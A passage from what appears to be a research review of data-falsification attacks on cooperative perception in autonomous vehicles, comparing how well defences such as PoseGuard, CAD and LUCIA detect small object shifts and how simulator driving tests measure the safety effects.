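Shifting a stopped vehicle out of the lane delayed braking in 4 of 10 runs. In those runs, the time to collision (how long until impact if nothing changes) fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5. In the worst case, the ego vehicle was still travelling at 22 kilometres per hour with 0.1 seconds left. At least one run ended in a collision. With only ten runs, the true rate of delayed braking could plausibly be between 12 and 74 per cent.

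### Why the trust scores hardly moved

The next table shows how many attacks each defence detected on OPV2V, with thresholds set so that each raised a false alarm in 5 per cent of clean cases. A defence that raised alarms at random at that rate would detect 5 per cent of attacks. PoseGuard is the team's own defence.

| Defence | Single shifts of 0.5–2 m: detected (%) | Repeated shifts of up to 0.5 m: detected (%) |
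|---|---|---|
| CAD | 47–73 | 5–13 |
| LUCIA | 7–10 | 5–9 |
| MADE | 8–9 | 7–8 |
| PoseGuard | 96–99 | 58–84 |

LUCIA compares whole feature maps, but the attack changes only about 50 of roughly 140,000 locations. With attentive fusion, the average trust score fell from 0.509 to 0.494, far too little to change the attacker's influence. ROBOSAC and MATE detected at most 5 per cent of attacks because they match overlapping boxes and treat a small shift as normal disagreement.

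CAD raises an alarm only when the conflict covers about 2.7 square metres or more. A four-metre-long car that appears half a metre to one side of its true position covers only two square metres of new ground.

SABER, which Liu and colleagues published five months later, might miss these shifts too, because a car half a metre out of place would probably still match its existing track.

*Day-to-Day Traffic Network Modeling under Route-Guidance Misinformation* (Ka and Ukkusuri, 2026) found a similar threshold in a model of drivers who receive false route guidance. When the errors were too small to reduce drivers' trust, the trust mechanism gave almost no protection. Above the threshold, the loss of trust reduced the attack's effect by about 91 per cent in one road network and 85 per cent in another. The model covers route choices across a city rather than braking or steering.

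### PoseGuard: checking the objects that affect the drive

PoseGuard limits its checks to objects that could change what the ego vehicle does. It works in three stages:

1. It identifies objects whose position matters, for instance by moving each box half a metre and testing whether the predicted path then crosses the ego vehicle's.
2. It compares the box detected from shared data with the one detected by the ego vehicle alone, and continues only if they disagree.
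3. It compares the vehicles' features inside that box and raises an alarm if they differ unusually.

The third stage resembles LUCIA's comparison but covers one object instead of the whole scene, so unchanged features elsewhere cannot hide the attack. It mainly detects features that the attacker has amplified. When the attacker neither amplified features nor used the refining network, PoseGuard caught only 9 to 15 per cent of attacks, but the attack's success rate also fell from 75–94 per cent to 42–68 per cent.

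The 80 per cent detection rate in the abstract comes from attentive fusion on OPV2V. On V2X-Real, PoseGuard detected 49 to 53 per cent of the repeated shifts. The detection tests on both datasets used only the third stage and assumed that the ego vehicle already knew which object mattered. The complete method could miss more attacks, because either of the earlier stages might discard the affected object.

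PoseGuard raised an alarm in all 22 closed-loop runs. However, the team did not report how the ego vehicle drove when it acted on these alarms, so the results do not show whether PoseGuard would have prevented the unnecessary braking or the collision.

### Comparing the driving tests

The studies differ too much for a direct comparison of their results.

| Source | Simulator | Number of tests | Problem with the data | Main safety measures |
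|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | SUMO | 12 traffic conditions, 10 runs each | None | Collision rate |
| Gao and colleagues | CARLA | 32 scenarios | Lost, late or false messages | Driving score, collisions |
| *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* | CARLA | 22 runs | Shifted objects | Unnecessary braking, time to collision |
| *Towards Collaborative Autonomous Driving* | CARLA | 67 routes | Optional delay and position error | Driving score, collision rates |

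SUMO can simulate hours of traffic, which suits studies of congestion, but it represents vehicles by their movements and does not generate the camera or lidar data that most attacks alter. CARLA generates this data, but the tests run in it covered few situations. The left-turn simulation by Liu and colleagues ended in a collision after an oncoming car was hidden continuously, but this single example does not provide a collision rate.

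### What it costs to ignore other vehicles

An ego vehicle that rejects every message can fall back on its own sensors. In the SafeCoop tests, driving without messages lowered the driving score from 55.9 to 34.7 and doubled vehicle collisions compared with honest sharing. In Coopernaut's three scenarios, the success rate was about half as high without sharing. Both studies focused on situations in which shared data was likely to help, so ignoring messages would probably do less harm in ordinary driving.

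How much sharing helps also depends on how well the vehicle can drive alone and how quickly messages arrive. In tests reported in *Select2Drive* (2025), with limited bandwidth, a system that used shared information scored only 3.31 points higher than TCP, a strong single-vehicle driving system.

In SafeCoop's tests, sharing messages without a defence scored 55.9 when the messages were honest and 30.3 when they were false, while driving without messages scored 34.7. By a rough calculation, accepting every message would therefore score higher on average than ignoring them all unless attackers falsified content on more than about 83 per cent of drives. This is a reason not to ignore messages permanently, but it does not justify accepting all of them, because an average score can hide a few serious crashes.

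The same calculation isn't possible for SafeCoop's defence, because Gao and colleagues did not report a driving score with the defence active and no attack under way. The defence's false alarms could remove useful messages on every drive, including the great majority without an attack.

Falling back partway through a drive may also be worse than never sharing. SafeCoop's vehicles had 1.49 vehicle collisions when they lost some of their messages, compared with 1.04 when they drove without any. The evidence is limited, because their overall driving score was still higher with some messages lost than with none sent, and the team gives no margins of error. But it suggests that engineers should test how a vehicle handles losing data it has relied on, as well as how it drives alone.

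A more selective fallback would use the ego vehicle's own sensors wherever it has a clear view, and shared data elsewhere. This could counter the half-metre shifts, which target nearby cars that the ego vehicle can see. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* considers this option but notes that nobody has found a reliable way to do it without losing information about hidden objects. The ego vehicle would have to judge correctly where its own view is good enough, and the fallback would still not block a false report of a car in the side road.
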